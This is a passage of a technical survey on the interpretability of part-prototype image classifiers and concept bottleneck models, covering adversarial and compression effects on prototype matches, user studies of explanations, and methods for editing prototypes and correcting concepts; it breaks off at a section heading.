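A person can learn what a prototype means from its picture only if she and the network agree on which image parts resemble it. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) proposed that the network should score patches as similar if and only if they look alike to people. Their experiments on ProtoPNet found failures in both directions.

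### How the two kinds of similarity come apart

ProtoPNet compares internal features that are trained to tell species apart, so its judgements of similarity can conflict with people's. *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a prototype that matches the wing of a chipping sparrow. A field sparrow has almost the same wing, but a strong match with it would count as evidence for the wrong species, so training discourages the match. The network therefore has to separate two wings that most people would call alike, and the prototype's picture doesn't show which small difference the network uses.

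The picture may also show the wrong area. Each cell of ProtoPNet's feature map seems to describe a square of 32 by 32 pixels. But every convolutional layer combines information from neighbouring positions, so the area that a cell's numbers depend on, called its receptive field, can be a large part of the photograph. A prototype taken from the cell at a bird's head may therefore also contain information about the branch under its feet.

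The software draws a heat map by stretching the 49 similarity scores over 50,176 pixels. The result looks smooth and precise, but stretching adds no information about which pixels produced the scores. *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues, 2023) describes a rusty blackbird prototype whose picture shows the neck. In the test photographs that matched it best, the highlighted area varied among the eyes, the beak and the neck.

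They also tried prototypical relevance propagation, a method that traces a prototype's score back through the layers to individual pixels. For one prototype of the red-breasted merganser, it highlighted the beak, but the prototype's picture showed the back of the head, so a user who saw only the picture would have no reason to think of the beak. The traced map may show more accurately what the prototype responds to, because it follows the network's connections.

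### Noise and compression

In their first experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues trained three ProtoPNets on bird photographs and chose test photographs that the networks classified correctly. They then searched for small pixel changes that would lower a prototype's score where it matched and raise it somewhere else. No colour value could change by more than 8 levels out of 255, a difference too small for people to notice. In one example, a prototype of a head matched the bird's head in the original photograph. In the altered photograph it matched the stomach, with an even higher score, and the network still named the right species.

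To measure how often this works, the researchers took 200 correctly classified photographs and tried to move each of the five best-matching prototypes. They counted a photograph as a success if at least one prototype moved. The success rate was 99.5% for a ProtoPNet built on ResNet-18 and 93.0% for one built on ResNet-34. Training the networks on photographs with similar noise reduced these rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but it also lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by about 20 percentage points, to 56.3% and 58.8%.

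Such noise doesn't occur by chance, so this experiment mainly shows what someone could do on purpose. The second experiment is more realistic. Hoffmann and colleagues randomly chose 100 of the 200 species and saved their photographs as JPEG files at 20% quality, leaving the other photographs unchanged. People can barely see the difference, and a real dataset could have the same flaw if its images came from two sources.

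The ProtoPNet built on ResNet-34 had learned 100 of the species from compressed photographs. It classified 82.1% of all test photographs correctly when the photographs of those species were compressed in the test too, but only 46.1% when none were. The photographs of the other 100 species were identical in both tests. If the network was about equally accurate on both groups in the first test, its accuracy on the species it had learned from compressed photographs must have fallen from about 82% to about 10% in the second.

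The network had therefore learned to use traces of compression to identify the species, which makes compression a confounder. The explanations did not reveal this, because the prototypes' pictures still showed ordinary parts of birds. When the researchers compressed a random half of all the training photographs, accuracy was 76.6% with compression and 77.7% without, and the similarity scores changed much less. This solution takes little effort, but a developer has to suspect compression first.

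A prototype-grounded concept model (PGCM) could have the same problem, because traces of compression are also present inside each part it cuts out.

More visible changes can also alter the matches. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues cropped a photograph of a western grebe to the head, and two of ProtoPNet's three best-matching prototypes then belonged to other species. After they rotated the photograph by 25 degrees, one of the top three was a patch of background from a photograph of another species. These are single examples, so we can't tell from them how often such errors occur. The same changes had no effect on ProtoTree, a network that arranges its prototypes in a decision tree.

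### Pixels outside the rectangle

In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) tested how much a prototype's score depends on pixels the user is not shown. For each test photograph of a bird, they took the best-matching prototype and drew the usual rectangle around the area of highest similarity. They then searched for changes outside the rectangle that would lower the score. If the score depended only on the pixels inside the rectangle, no change outside it could lower the score.

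The researchers also developed two remedies. Masking covers random rectangles in the training photographs with grey or noise. With the alignment loss, the network processes each training photograph twice, the second time with everything outside the matched area blacked out, and is penalised for differences between the two similarity maps. The table gives the results, in per cent, for four networks before and after the best combination of remedies. ProtoPool shares prototypes between species, and TesNet measures similarity by projecting a patch's list of numbers onto the prototype's.

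| Network | Fall in similarity score | Accuracy before and after the pixel changes | Fall in score with remedies | Accuracy before and after, with remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7 | 76.4, 68.2 | 1.7 | 76.5, 74.0 |
| ProtoPool | 11.2 | 80.8, 76.0 | 8.4 | 81.2, 77.4 |
| ProtoTree | 6.5 | 82.5, 70.4 | 1.7 | 82.9, 78.0 |
| TesNet | 3.4 | 81.6, 75.8 | 0.1 | 82.6, 81.5 |

ProtoPNet's explanations depended most on hidden pixels. After the changes, an average of 13.5 more prototypes from wrong species outscored the one that had originally matched best. ProtoPNet's score fell by only 7.0% when it used VGG16, which has smaller receptive fields, instead of ResNet-34. This supports the researchers' explanation that large receptive fields contribute to the problem.

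The remedies did not reduce accuracy on ordinary photographs, although the alignment loss lengthened training by about 40%. For ProtoPNet, masking alone reduced the fall in the score to 5.0% and raised accuracy from 76.4% to 78.6%. On a dataset of cars, masking alone made no difference to ProtoPNet, but adding the alignment loss reduced the fall from 28.4% to 1.3%. Neither remedy helped ProtoPool much.

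The test searches for the most damaging changes, so it shows how much pixels outside the rectangle can matter, not how much they matter in a typical photograph. The PGCM for faces and digits avoids this problem by blacking out the rest of the photograph. The version for birds has no rectangle to check.

### Does a prototype keep to one body part?

Huang, Xue and colleagues measured whether a prototype matches the same body part in different photographs. In every test photograph of the prototype's species, they centred a 72-by-72-pixel box on the best match and recorded which annotated body parts were inside. They called a prototype consistent if the same body part was in the box in at least 80% of the photographs. The consistency score is the share of prototypes that meet this threshold.

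They also added random noise to the photographs and checked whether the box still contained exactly the same parts. The stability score is the share of photographs in which the parts stayed the same, averaged over all prototypes. The table gives the lowest and highest results, in per cent, across five underlying image networks. Deformable ProtoPNet lets the pieces of a prototype move relative to one another.

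| Network | Consistency | Stability | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 10.0–21.5 | 19.8–28.9 | 68.7–73.2 |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1–31.6 | 53.8–60.4 | 78.0–80.2 |
| ProtoPool | 32.4–48.5 | 55.3–62.7 | 78.4–82.0 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 39.9–61.4 | 53.5–64.7 | 77.9–83.3 |
| TesNet | 46.8–63.1 | 58.2–67.5 | 81.4–84.8 |
| Improved model of Huang, Xue and colleagues | 56.5–72.0 | 63.5–72.1 | 82.5–86.5 |

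On every image network, at least two-thirds of ProtoPNet's prototypes failed the consistency test. A user who named such a prototype after the part in its picture would often be wrong about which part it matched in new photographs. The improved model does much better without body-part labels in training. It uses a cross-layer alignment loss like ProtoCBM's. It also calculates each species' score from that species' own prototypes only, so a match to a chipping sparrow's wing no longer lowers the field sparrow's score. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) raised consistency by 3.8 to 9.4 percentage points over earlier methods on four image networks.

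The more accurate networks generally had more consistent prototypes too, so developers may not have to choose between accuracy and consistency. But a high consistency score still leaves much of a prototype's meaning unclear, because the box covers about a tenth of a 224-pixel-wide photograph, enough to include a bird's eye, forehead and beak together.

PIP-Net, a part-prototype network from 2023, is designed to learn a measure of similarity closer to people's. The first stage of training uses no species labels. It makes two altered versions of each photograph, for example with different crops and colours, and rewards the network for assigning the same patch to the same prototype in both. People would still recognise the patch after such changes, so the network learns to ignore some of the differences that people ignore. The second stage connects the prototypes to the species.

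PIP-Net introduced a measure called purity, which is the share of a prototype's strongest-matching image patches that contain the same annotated body part. Unlike the consistency score, purity gives partial credit to a prototype that usually matches the same part but falls short of a fixed threshold.

*DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) compared PIP-Net with its own method on birds, using the same modern image network for both. PIP-Net's purity was 37.3% after the first stage and 47.0% after the second. DisParQ, which learns its prototypes without species labels, reached 54.5%. It assigns every patch of a photograph to exactly one of 1,024 prototypes and allows at most 16 different prototypes per photograph. A linear classifier trained on its output identified 89.4% of the birds, compared with 90.4% for the original image network. Newer prototypes can therefore be purer and more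 accurate than older ones, but on average almost half of a prototype's strongest matches still don't contain its usual body part.

### A bird classifier with car prototypes

A prototype network's accuracy is weak evidence that its pictures explain its answers. In *Birds look like cars* (2025), Hubert Baniecki and Przemyslaw Biecek trained ProtoViT, a part-prototype network built on a vision transformer, to classify birds using prototypes taken from photographs of cars. At first, this lowered accuracy by about 12.5 percentage points on average. Further training adapted the network to the car prototypes and recovered about 9 points, leaving a final loss of about 3.5 points.

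A classifier can identify birds fairly well even when its explanations are pictures of car parts. Some matches have a visible basis (one prototype, for example, links orange areas on birds and cars), but a car part is still not a sensible explanation of a bird's species.

Anyone who looked at these prototypes would notice the cars. In a second version of the experiment, the prototypes came from photographs of bird species outside the dataset, so a user who isn't a birder could easily accept them as evidence. The average loss of accuracy in this version was 3.5 points at first and about 1.5 points after the further training. The experiment shows that a network with good accuracy can still have misleading prototypes. It doesn't show how often ordinary training produces them, because the researchers manipulated the networks on purpose.

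### What people can tell from the pictures

The tests described so far compare a network's matches with annotations or measure how its scores change. Kim and colleagues (2022) developed HIVE, a method for testing visual explanations on people. One of their examples, which *This looks like what?* reproduces, shows how ProtoTree classified a photograph of a bird. The network gave the matched parts similarity scores between 0.960 and 0.993, but a person may see them as unrelated.

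HIVE has also influenced later studies. In *This Looks Like Those*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues used a similar design to test ProtoConcepts, their method for showing several examples of each prototype.

ProtoConcepts represents a prototype by a centre and a radius instead of a single list of numbers. All training patches within that radius get the same similarity score, so the software can show any of them as an example. ProtoPNet's prototype for the ruby-throated hummingbird seemed to represent the male's red throat. The examples from ProtoConcepts suggested a broader feature, a grey head that changes to a white breast, with a red or grey throat.

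If the radius is too small, many prototypes contain no training patch and have to be removed. In one experiment, a starting radius of 4.0 left only 61 of 202 prototypes, with an accuracy of 81.5%, while one of 4.5 left 188, with an accuracy of 85.2%. If the radius is too large, a prototype's examples may have little in common. With suitable settings, ProtoConcepts was about as accurate as the networks it modified.

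In the user study, participants had to work out which of two species the network had predicted for each of ten photographs. They could see the best-matching prototypes for both species but not the network's probabilities. Ma and colleagues collected 50 responses through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for short tasks. Participants given ProtoConcepts' explanations chose correctly 62.1% of the time. Those given ProtoPNet's explanations chose correctly 51.5% of the time, which is not significantly better than guessing.

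The difference between the two groups was statistically significant (p = 0.003), but it may not come from a better understanding of the prototypes. Several pictures also show more of what a species looks like, so participants could have recognised the bird and assumed that the network had done the same. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could ask participants which parts of new images a prototype will match.

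Using photographs of birds, cars and everyday objects, Pardyl and colleagues asked 120 people which of four regions in a new image each prototype corresponded to. Participants were right 69% of the time for DisParQ, 60% for PIP-Net and 53% for CFM, a third method that relies on a vision-language model. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. If participants either knew the answer or guessed at random, they knew it for about 59% of DisParQ's prototypes and 47% of PIP-Net's.

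This is the most direct evidence so far that people can predict a network's matches. It covers only where a match occurs, not which property of the region the prototype responds to. Pardyl and colleagues warn that concepts that look coherent may still encode misleading correlations.

Results also depend on the difficulty of the task. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues asked 15 people to guess a class from its prototypes, with ten very different options such as airliner, dragonfly and grand piano. Participants were right 98% of the time for ProtoPNet and 55% for ProtoTree, whose prototypes often come from other classes. But only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20% of ProtoTree's were rated useful for identifying their class by all participants. A few clear pictures can be enough to identify an airliner, even if most are uninformative. In *ProDG* (2026), which tests generated prototypes, participants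 were less accurate on birds than on the more varied classes of ImageNet.

Sinhamahapatra and colleagues also trained ProtoPNet on simple computer-rendered shapes, where a person would expect one prototype for each shape. All the prototypes for one class showed the background, yet the network had high test accuracy. Users might easily notice such prototypes, but they couldn't tell from the pictures alone which features of the background the network had used.

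### How much can one person inspect?

Even if each picture is clear, a long list of concepts may be too much work. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 125 Mechanical Turk participants. The explanations used a list of concepts to calculate a score for each of four kinds of scene. For each of ten photographs, participants marked which concepts were present and then chose the scene they thought the model had predicted. Different groups worked with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and a fourth group saw example photographs instead.

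| Explanation | Concepts present that participants found | Median time per photograph | Correct guesses of the model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

With longer concept lists, participants spent more time on each photograph but less on each concept, about 1.4 seconds with 32 concepts and 2.2 seconds with 8. They also missed more of the concepts that were present. The extra concepts didn't help them predict the model's answer, and the example photographs worked almost as well and took less time.

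Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using no more than 32 concepts in an explanation, based mainly on participants' preferences. When participants could choose between 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts, with more concepts giving more accurate explanations, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 and only 6% chose 64. The recognition test stopped at 32 concepts, and performance had already dropped between 8 and 16, so the results don't establish 32 as the most concepts people can manage. The researchers also expect that developers looking for faults might accept longer explanations than ordinary users would.

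The PGCMs of Colamonaco and colleagues have between 30 and 350 prototypes, but checking an alignment table differs from the task in the study. Participants had to go through the list again for every photograph, while a developer can check a table once, take breaks and divide the rows among several people. The developer also compares each row with its own picture and doesn't have to combine the rows into a prediction.

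The CLEVR-Hans3 table has 100 prototypes with about four concepts each. At the study's 1.4 to 2.2 seconds per concept, checking it would take roughly 10 to 15 minutes. The bird table has 39,200 entries, which would take roughly 16 to 24 hours. If about one in ten concepts is active, checking only those would take around two hours, but the reader would miss concepts that the model had wrongly left out of a row.

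Mistakes may be more of a problem than speed. Even with only eight concepts, participants missed more than a quarter of those that were present. Some of these misses may be due to unclear concepts or disagreement with the labels rather than carelessness. But if people overlook wrong entries in a table at a similar rate, a second reader would be worthwhile.

### Testing whether people can find the errors

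To test whether people can verify alignment, researchers need to know what is wrong with the model. They could plant errors in some models, leave others unchanged, and ask participants to mark every concept they think is misaligned. Colamonaco and colleagues did not have participants inspect their tables, and studies of other prototype networks mostly measured whether people could predict a class or find a matching region.

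The planted errors should include both wrong tables and wrong matches. To create a wrong table, researchers could change "blue" to "red" in the row for a blue cylinder. To create a wrong match, they could train a model on images in which all large cubes are grey, then check that the model uses the colour to recognise the shape. The prototype would show a large grey cube with a correct list of concepts, so participants might need to look at matches in new images to find the fault.

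For each type of error, the researchers would measure the detection rate, the share of planted errors that participants find. They would also need the false-alarm rate, the share of correct entries that participants mark as wrong. Suppose a table has 100 rows, 5 of them wrong, and a participant finds 80% of the wrong rows but also marks 10% of the correct ones. She would mark 4 wrong rows and 9 or 10 correct ones. If she deleted every row she marked, most of the deletions would be mistakes.

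A comparison group should look for the same errors using only concept names, accuracy figures and heat maps. Without this group, a high detection rate might only mean that the planted errors were obvious. For birds or medical images, some participants should be experts, since others may not know what a concept should look like.

The sessions would also have to be long enough for a realistic table. In *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), a study of prototypes adapted to individual users, the 54 participants took between 6 and 10 minutes on average. At the speeds estimated above, that is too short to check even the 100 prototypes for CLEVR-Hans3. Researchers could give different groups tables of 30, 100 and 350 rows and record the time spent on each row, to find the length at which people start to miss errors they would catch in a shorter table.

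## What happens when a person edits the prototypes of a concept model?

A person who finds a fault in a prototype-grounded concept model (PGCM) can correct it in two ways. Prototype editing changes the alignment table, so it affects every photograph the model classifies afterwards. An intervention changes the result for one photograph without changing the table. Suppose a row of the table shows a blue cylinder but lists "red". Editing the row fixes the problem permanently, while a user relying on interventions would have to repeat the correction for every blue cylinder.

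### Relabelling, removing and adding prototypes

To relabel a prototype, the user changes the concepts in its row. Image parts match the prototype as before, but the model now copies different concepts to them. To remove a prototype, the user deletes its row. The softmax then redistributes the deleted prototype's selection probability, q, among the remaining prototypes in proportion to their existing probabilities, so each of those is divided by 1 − q.

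Suppose a handwritten 3 matches three prototypes, one of which has the wrong label:

| Prototype | Selection probability | After removing the wrong row |
|---|---|---|
| Picture of a 3, labelled "digit is 1" | 0.55 | – |
| Picture of a 3, labelled "digit is 3" | 0.42 | 0.93 |
| Picture of an 8, labelled "digit is 8" | 0.03 | 0.07 |

Before any edit, the model classifies this digit as a 1. Removing the wrong row gives "digit is 3" a probability of about 0.93, and relabelling that row instead gives 0.97, so either edit corrects the prediction.

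Removal can fail when no other prototype shows the same kind of part. If the wrong row holds the only picture of a green 3, deleting it makes every green 3 match the next best prototype. That might be a red 3, which has the right concept, or a green 8, which doesn't. Removal is better suited to prototypes that would be useless under any label, such as a picture of a watermark. Even then, parts that used to match the watermark will match another prototype, because a PGCM has no minimum threshold for a match.

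To add a prototype, the user supplies an image part from the dataset or a picture made by hand. The encoder computes a list of numbers for the picture, and the concept decoder proposes concepts for it. The user should check these concepts, since a decoder trained on faulty labels may repeat their errors. The model also compares the new prototype with every image part and may match it to parts the user did not have in mind. Because dot products grow with the size of the numbers, the model could match a prototype with large numbers to parts that it barely resembles.

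None of these edits retrains the encoder, so they can't fully repair a model whose table is correct but whose matches are wrong. For example, the encoder that responds to the outline of hair and ignores its colour matches long, wavy, brown hair to a blond prototype. The user could add a prototype with long, wavy, brown hair, but the encoder would give the two prototypes nearly the same numbers. Both would match any hair of that shape about equally well, so the model would match brown hair to one or the other almost at random, instead of consistently to the blond one.

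### A test with planted label errors

Colamonaco and colleagues tested relabelling and removal by corrupting the concept labels of ColorMNIST+, the dataset of paired coloured digits. In the training and validation images, they changed the label of each 3 to 1 with a probability of 30%, and the label of each 4 to 8 with the same probability. Some of the resulting prototypes showed one digit and had the label of another. The researchers then corrected or deleted these rows and measured concept accuracy on test images with clean labels. The figures are percentages, averaged over three training runs, with the variation between runs:

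| Edit | Concept accuracy before | Concept accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the wrong prototypes | 92.9 ± 0.3 | 96.9 ± 0.9 |
| Relabelling the wrong prototypes | 92.8 ± 0.2 | 97.8 ± 1.4 |

Both gains are much larger than the variation between runs. Relabelling scored 0.9 points higher than removal, as one would expect if some wrong rows were the only good match for certain digits, but the difference is too small to be reliable. A PGCM trained on clean labels reached 99.2%, so removal recovered about two-thirds of the lost accuracy and relabelling almost four-fifths. The remaining loss may be due to the encoder, which had also learned from the corrupted labels. Colamonaco and colleagues also corrupted the labels of CLEVR-Hans3, the dataset of rendered objects, and report that the same edits raised accuracy there.

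The experiment shows that a few changes to a table can improve a model's concepts on new images without retraining. But it is an easy case, because the researchers knew which errors they had planted, anyone can see that a 3 is not a 1, and the digit table has only 30 rows. No study participants searched for the errors or made the edits, so the experiment didn't measure how much accuracy would improve if users missed some wrong rows or "corrected" some right ones. The reported gains are also for the concepts, not the sums that the model computes from them. Nobody has yet tested what happens when users add prototypes.

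A comparison with an ordinary concept bottleneck model (CBM) trained on the same corrupted labels would also help. Since 70% of the 3s kept their correct label, a CBM that had learned these proportions would give "digit is 3" a probability of about 0.7 and "digit is 1" about 0.3, which round to the correct answer. A PGCM can do worse because it may devote a separate prototype to the mislabelled 3s, which look the same as the others. Part of the benefit of editing could therefore come from repairing a weakness of the PGCM.

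### Lasting edits without prototypes

Colamonaco and colleagues write that standard CBMs don't allow such edits. A standard CBM has no rows to correct, but developers can change its concepts in other ways. *Editable Concept Bottleneck Models* describes how to correct individual concept labels in a trained CBM. With the methods in *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), developers can make the same kind of correction, change the set of concepts, and add or remove training data, all without retraining from scratch.

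These methods require someone to find the wrong labels in the training data. In the digit experiment, that would mean checking every image labelled "1" or "8". The user of a PGCM only has to find the wrong rows among 30. However, correcting the training labels can change what the concept predictor responds to, which relabelling a row can't do.

Post-hoc CBMs allow a more limited edit. Developers start with a trained network, discard its final classifier and represent each concept as a direction in the network's internal features. To find the direction for "dog", they can fit a straight boundary between the features of images with and without dogs and take the direction perpendicular to it, or they can use CLIP's numerical representation of the word "dog". They then train a new classifier to predict the answer from the resulting concept values.

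*Posthoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) proposes lasting edits to this classifier. Suppose most bedrooms in the training photographs contain a dog, so the classifier gives "dog" a large weight for "bedroom". A user who notices this can set the weight to zero, which is called pruning. A dog then no longer counts as direct evidence for a bedroom in any photograph.

Pruning changes how much a concept counts but not what it means. If the direction for "dog" also responds to sofas, it will still do so after the edit, and the concept will still mislead anyone who reads it. The model may also keep relying on dogs through other concepts, such as "fur" or "leash", after the user has pruned "dog".

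Evidence that pruning improves accuracy is mixed. A user study of post-hoc CBMs found that people's edits could improve a model without retraining. Midavaine, Cánez Ildefonso and colleagues tried to reproduce the main findings but did not reproduce the claim about global editing. On a dataset designed to contain misleading concepts, pruning raised accuracy from 86.37% to 86.39%, and pruning followed by rescaling the remaining weights gave 86.38%, both negligible changes. But the unedited model already did well, so it may not have relied much on the misleading concept, in which case pruning had little to fix.

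### Revising concepts that have no names yet

PGCMs and post-hoc CBMs both start with named concepts. *Interactive Disentanglement* (Stammer et al., 2022) lets a person revise concepts that a network learned without names. Its interactive Concept Swapping Network (iCSN) stores prototypes in separate slots and represents each image by the slots it matches. A decoder then reconstructs the image from this representation. The prototypes are implicit, meaning they are internal vectors without pictures of their own, but a person can work out what a slot stands for by looking at the images that use it.

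The network trains on pairs of images that share a property, such as a red circle and a red square. It encodes both images, swaps the parts of the two representations that should hold the colour, and rebuilds each image with the other's colour code. If the circle's colour code also contained information about its shape, the rebuilt square could come out rounded, which would increase the reconstruction error. Training therefore pushes shape information out of the colour code. This is weak supervision, because the labels need to indicate that the two objects share a colour but not that the colour is red.

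Swapping can't separate features that always occur together. If every pair of red objects in the training images also had the same size, the colour code could include size without increasing the error. The same problem makes "black tail" and "black back" hard to tell apart in a CBM, but here a person can check for it by comparing the images in a slot.

Stammer and colleagues tested the method on Elementary Concept Reasoning, a new dataset of images of geometric objects. In their revision experiments, they simulated the person's feedback. One fault they addressed was a confusion between pentagons and circles. A fault like this is easy to see once the images are sorted by slot, because both shapes appear in the same group.

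Revising an iCSN can change more than relabelling a PGCM row does. When pentagons and circles share a slot, renaming it does not separate them, so the network has to represent them differently. Simple geometric objects are about as easy to inspect as coloured digits, so these experiments do not show whether people could revise concepts such as "hooked beak" in photographs.

### Correcting one image through its prototypes

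A user can correct how a PGCM matches the parts of a single image without changing the table. If the model has matched someone's brown hair with a blond prototype, the user can choose a better prototype and give it all the probability. This corrects every concept for the hair at once, including colour and texture, but the user has to find a suitable picture in the table. The user can instead exclude the blond prototype, which only requires looking at the match. The other prototypes then share its probability, but the next best match may also be wrong.

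The user can also correct a concept by name. In an ordinary concept intervention, this changes only that concept. A PGCM can instead exclude every prototype that contradicts the correction, so Colamonaco and colleagues note that a single correction may change all the other concepts too. To exclude a prototype, the model must set its selection probability to zero. Setting its similarity score to zero before the softmax would not be enough, because the exponential of zero is 1 and the prototype could still be selected.

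For example, suppose a part matches a red sphere with probability 0.6 and a blue cylinder with probability 0.4. The model switches on "red" and "sphere". The user sees that the object isn't red and says so. The table shows the resulting concepts and how many of the four concepts would be wrong for two possible objects.

| Correction | Concepts switched on | Errors if the object is a blue cylinder | Errors if the object is a blue sphere |
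|---|---|---|---|
| None | Red, sphere | 4 | 2 |
| Switch off "red" only | Sphere | 3 | 1 |
| Exclude all red prototypes | Blue, cylinder | 0 | 2 |

Excluding the red sphere corrects everything if the object is a blue cylinder. But if it is a blue sphere, the user has fixed the colour and made the shape wrong, when it was right before. Colamonaco and colleagues acknowledge that an intervention may wrongly change other concepts.

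The user could then say that the object is a sphere. If the table contains a blue sphere, the model will choose it. If it doesn't, the two corrections together exclude every prototype, leaving no probability to redistribute. A PGCM therefore needs a rule for this case, such as going back to changing one concept at a time.

### Why the method helps more with birds than with faces

Colamonaco and colleagues compared excluding prototypes with correcting concepts separately on datasets of digits (ColorMNIST+), birds (CUB) and faces (CelebA). They measured accuracy as they corrected more and more concepts in a random order. Excluding prototypes worked better on digits, much better on birds, and worse on faces. Accuracy on the final answers followed a similar pattern, with large gains on birds. No method improved it much on faces, where excluding prototypes sometimes did slightly worse than correcting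 concepts separately.

They explain the difference by how strongly the concepts are correlated. In CUB, all birds of a species have the same concept labels, so each correction helps to identify the species. If a concept is true of 20 of the 200 species, confirming it rules out the other 180 and all their prototypes. Once only a few similar species remain, almost all the other concepts are settled. In CelebA, knowing that someone has blond hair barely helps to predict whether it is wavy.

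The CelebA table is also probably too short to cover every combination of hair concepts. If so, excluding the prototypes that contradict one correction can leave only matches that are wrong in another way, as with the blue sphere.

The species-wide labels probably also make the bird results better than they would be in real use. Suppose a species has the label "red belly" but the female's belly is brown. A birder who looked at a female and correctly said "not red" would exclude the prototypes of that species, whereas a program that takes its corrections from the species labels never would.

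The PGCM's advantage may also come partly from the slow way the CBM was corrected in the comparison. Colamonaco and colleagues appear to correct concepts one at a time in random order, so marking a digit as a 4 leaves the CBM's other nine digit concepts unchanged. Koh and colleagues corrected mutually exclusive concepts together in their bird experiments. If the same rule were used for digits, one correction would set all ten concepts correctly in a CBM, as it does in the PGCM.

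### Spreading a correction without prototypes

Two other methods let one correction influence related concepts. One of them, *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Singhi, Kim and colleagues, 2024), adds a small neural network between the concept predictor and the task predictor. After each correction, this realignment network takes the full list of concept values and updates those the user hasn't supplied. The software then asks the user about the concept whose updated probability is closest to 0.5, because the model is least certain about it.

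To train the realignment network, the researchers simulate a series of corrections on the training images. After each one, they compare the updated list with the true concepts and penalise the differences. Training needs only the concept labels that a CBM already requires, and the original model can stay unchanged.

The table shows how many corrections a sequentially trained CBM needed to reach several targets. The concept loss measures the error in the predicted concepts. For birds, each correction covers a group of related concepts, such as all the wing colours. The animal dataset, Animals with Attributes 2, has 50 classes and 85 attributes.

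| Target | Corrections without realignment | Corrections with realignment |
|---|---|---|
| Birds: concept loss falls from 0.6 to 0.06 | 23 | 11 |
| Birds: 93.9% of species correct | 24 | 16 |
| Animals: concept loss falls from 0.17 to 0.017 | More than 60 | 16 |
| Animals: 98% of classes correct | 19 | 12 |

Singhi and colleagues emphasise that realignment can save over 70% of the corrections, as measured by concept loss on the animal dataset. Measured by the final answers, it saved about a third on both datasets. That is still useful if an expert's time is expensive, but a person would have to answer 16 questions about each bird to get the full benefit.

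On CelebA, realignment reduced the total concept loss over the corrections by only 4%, compared with 53% for birds and 73% for animals. Singhi and colleagues attribute this to CelebA having only eight concepts, with noisy labels. Even with all eight corrected, the CBM's accuracy was below 38%. Both realignment and the PGCM's exclusion rule therefore work best when the concepts are closely tied to the class.

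The benefit also depends on how the user chooses what to correct. A realignment network trained on corrections of the least certain concepts still helped when the corrections came in random order, but it helped less than a network trained on random corrections. Real users may follow neither pattern and instead start with, for example, the most obvious mistake. Nobody has measured how well the method works in that case.

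Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, use an explicit formula instead of a second network. Their model predicts a score (logit) for each concept, together with a covariance matrix that describes how the scores tend to vary together. When a person corrects concept 1, the expected score for concept 2 changes from μ₂ to

μ₂ + (σ₁₂ / σ₁²) × (η₁ − μ₁),

where μ₁ is the predicted score for concept 1, η₁ is its corrected score, σ₁² is its variance, and σ₁₂ is the covariance of the two scores. If the scores are unrelated, σ₁₂ is zero and concept 2 stays the same.

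The person only says "yes" or "no", so the method has to choose the corrected score η₁. Koh and colleagues' rule sets the score for "yes" to the 95th percentile of the training data, which could be lower than the score the model predicted. If the model had predicted a score of 4 for "yellow" and the 95th percentile was 3, confirming that the bird is yellow would lower the score and make a yellow crown seem less likely.

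Vandenhirtz and colleagues move the score in the direction of the correction, as far as a confidence region around the prediction allows. For a single concept and a 95% region, the limit is 1.96 standard deviations. Suppose the model gives "mainly yellow" a score of −1, or a probability of 27%, and "yellow crown" a score of −0.5, or 38%. The variance of the first score is 4, and the covariance between the two scores is 3. If a person says the bird is mainly yellow, the first score rises by 1.96 × 2 = 3.92. The second rises by three-quarters of that (the covariance divided by the variance), to 2.44, and the probability of a yellow crown becomes 92%.

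The researchers report that this makes interventions significantly more effective on artificial data and on images, including a dataset with concept labels from CLIP. But the confidence region isn't always the best choice. In the later comparison in *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, it often gave the most accurate concepts, while a strategy called Hard usually gave the best or nearly the best final answers.

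With these methods, if colour and shape vary independently in the training images, their covariance is close to zero, so "not red" would leave the shape unchanged. The blue sphere would keep its correct shape, but the blue cylinder would need a second correction. In a PGCM, the shape changes because the next best prototype is a cylinder, whether or not blue objects are usually cylinders.

Learned correlations can also mislead. A model that has learned from CLEVR-Hans3 that the large cubes of class one are grey could respond to the correction "not grey" by lowering the probability of "large" or "cube". The confounder would then distort concepts that had been right.

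Users can see such side effects more easily in some models than in others. After a correction, a PGCM can show the newly chosen prototype beside the image part, and a user who sees a cylinder next to a sphere can choose another match. A stochastic CBM with one covariance matrix for the whole dataset lets users look up which concepts move together, although the matrix for the bird concepts has 112 rows and columns. A realignment network shows only the updated values, so users would have to compare the lists from before and after each correction to see what else changed.

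Each of these corrections applies to only one image. Vandenhirtz and colleagues mention a 2023 method by Steinmann and colleagues that stores past interventions and automatically reapplies them to similar inputs. This saves the user from repeating a correction, but it also repeats mistaken corrections. A stored correction of "not red" would help with later blue cylinders only if the model classed them as similar to the first one. The method therefore depends on the same kind of similarity that causes wrong matches in prototype networks.

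## Can retraining make a network give up a bad prototype?

Retraining can make a network give up a bad prototype if it penalises the feature that the prototype matches. If a developer only deletes the prototype and keeps training on the same photographs, the network may relearn the same feature. Bontempelli and colleagues developed ProtoPDebug to prevent this. It stores examples of what a person has rejected and trains a ProtoPNet to keep its prototypes away from them.

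### Why a deleted prototype can come back

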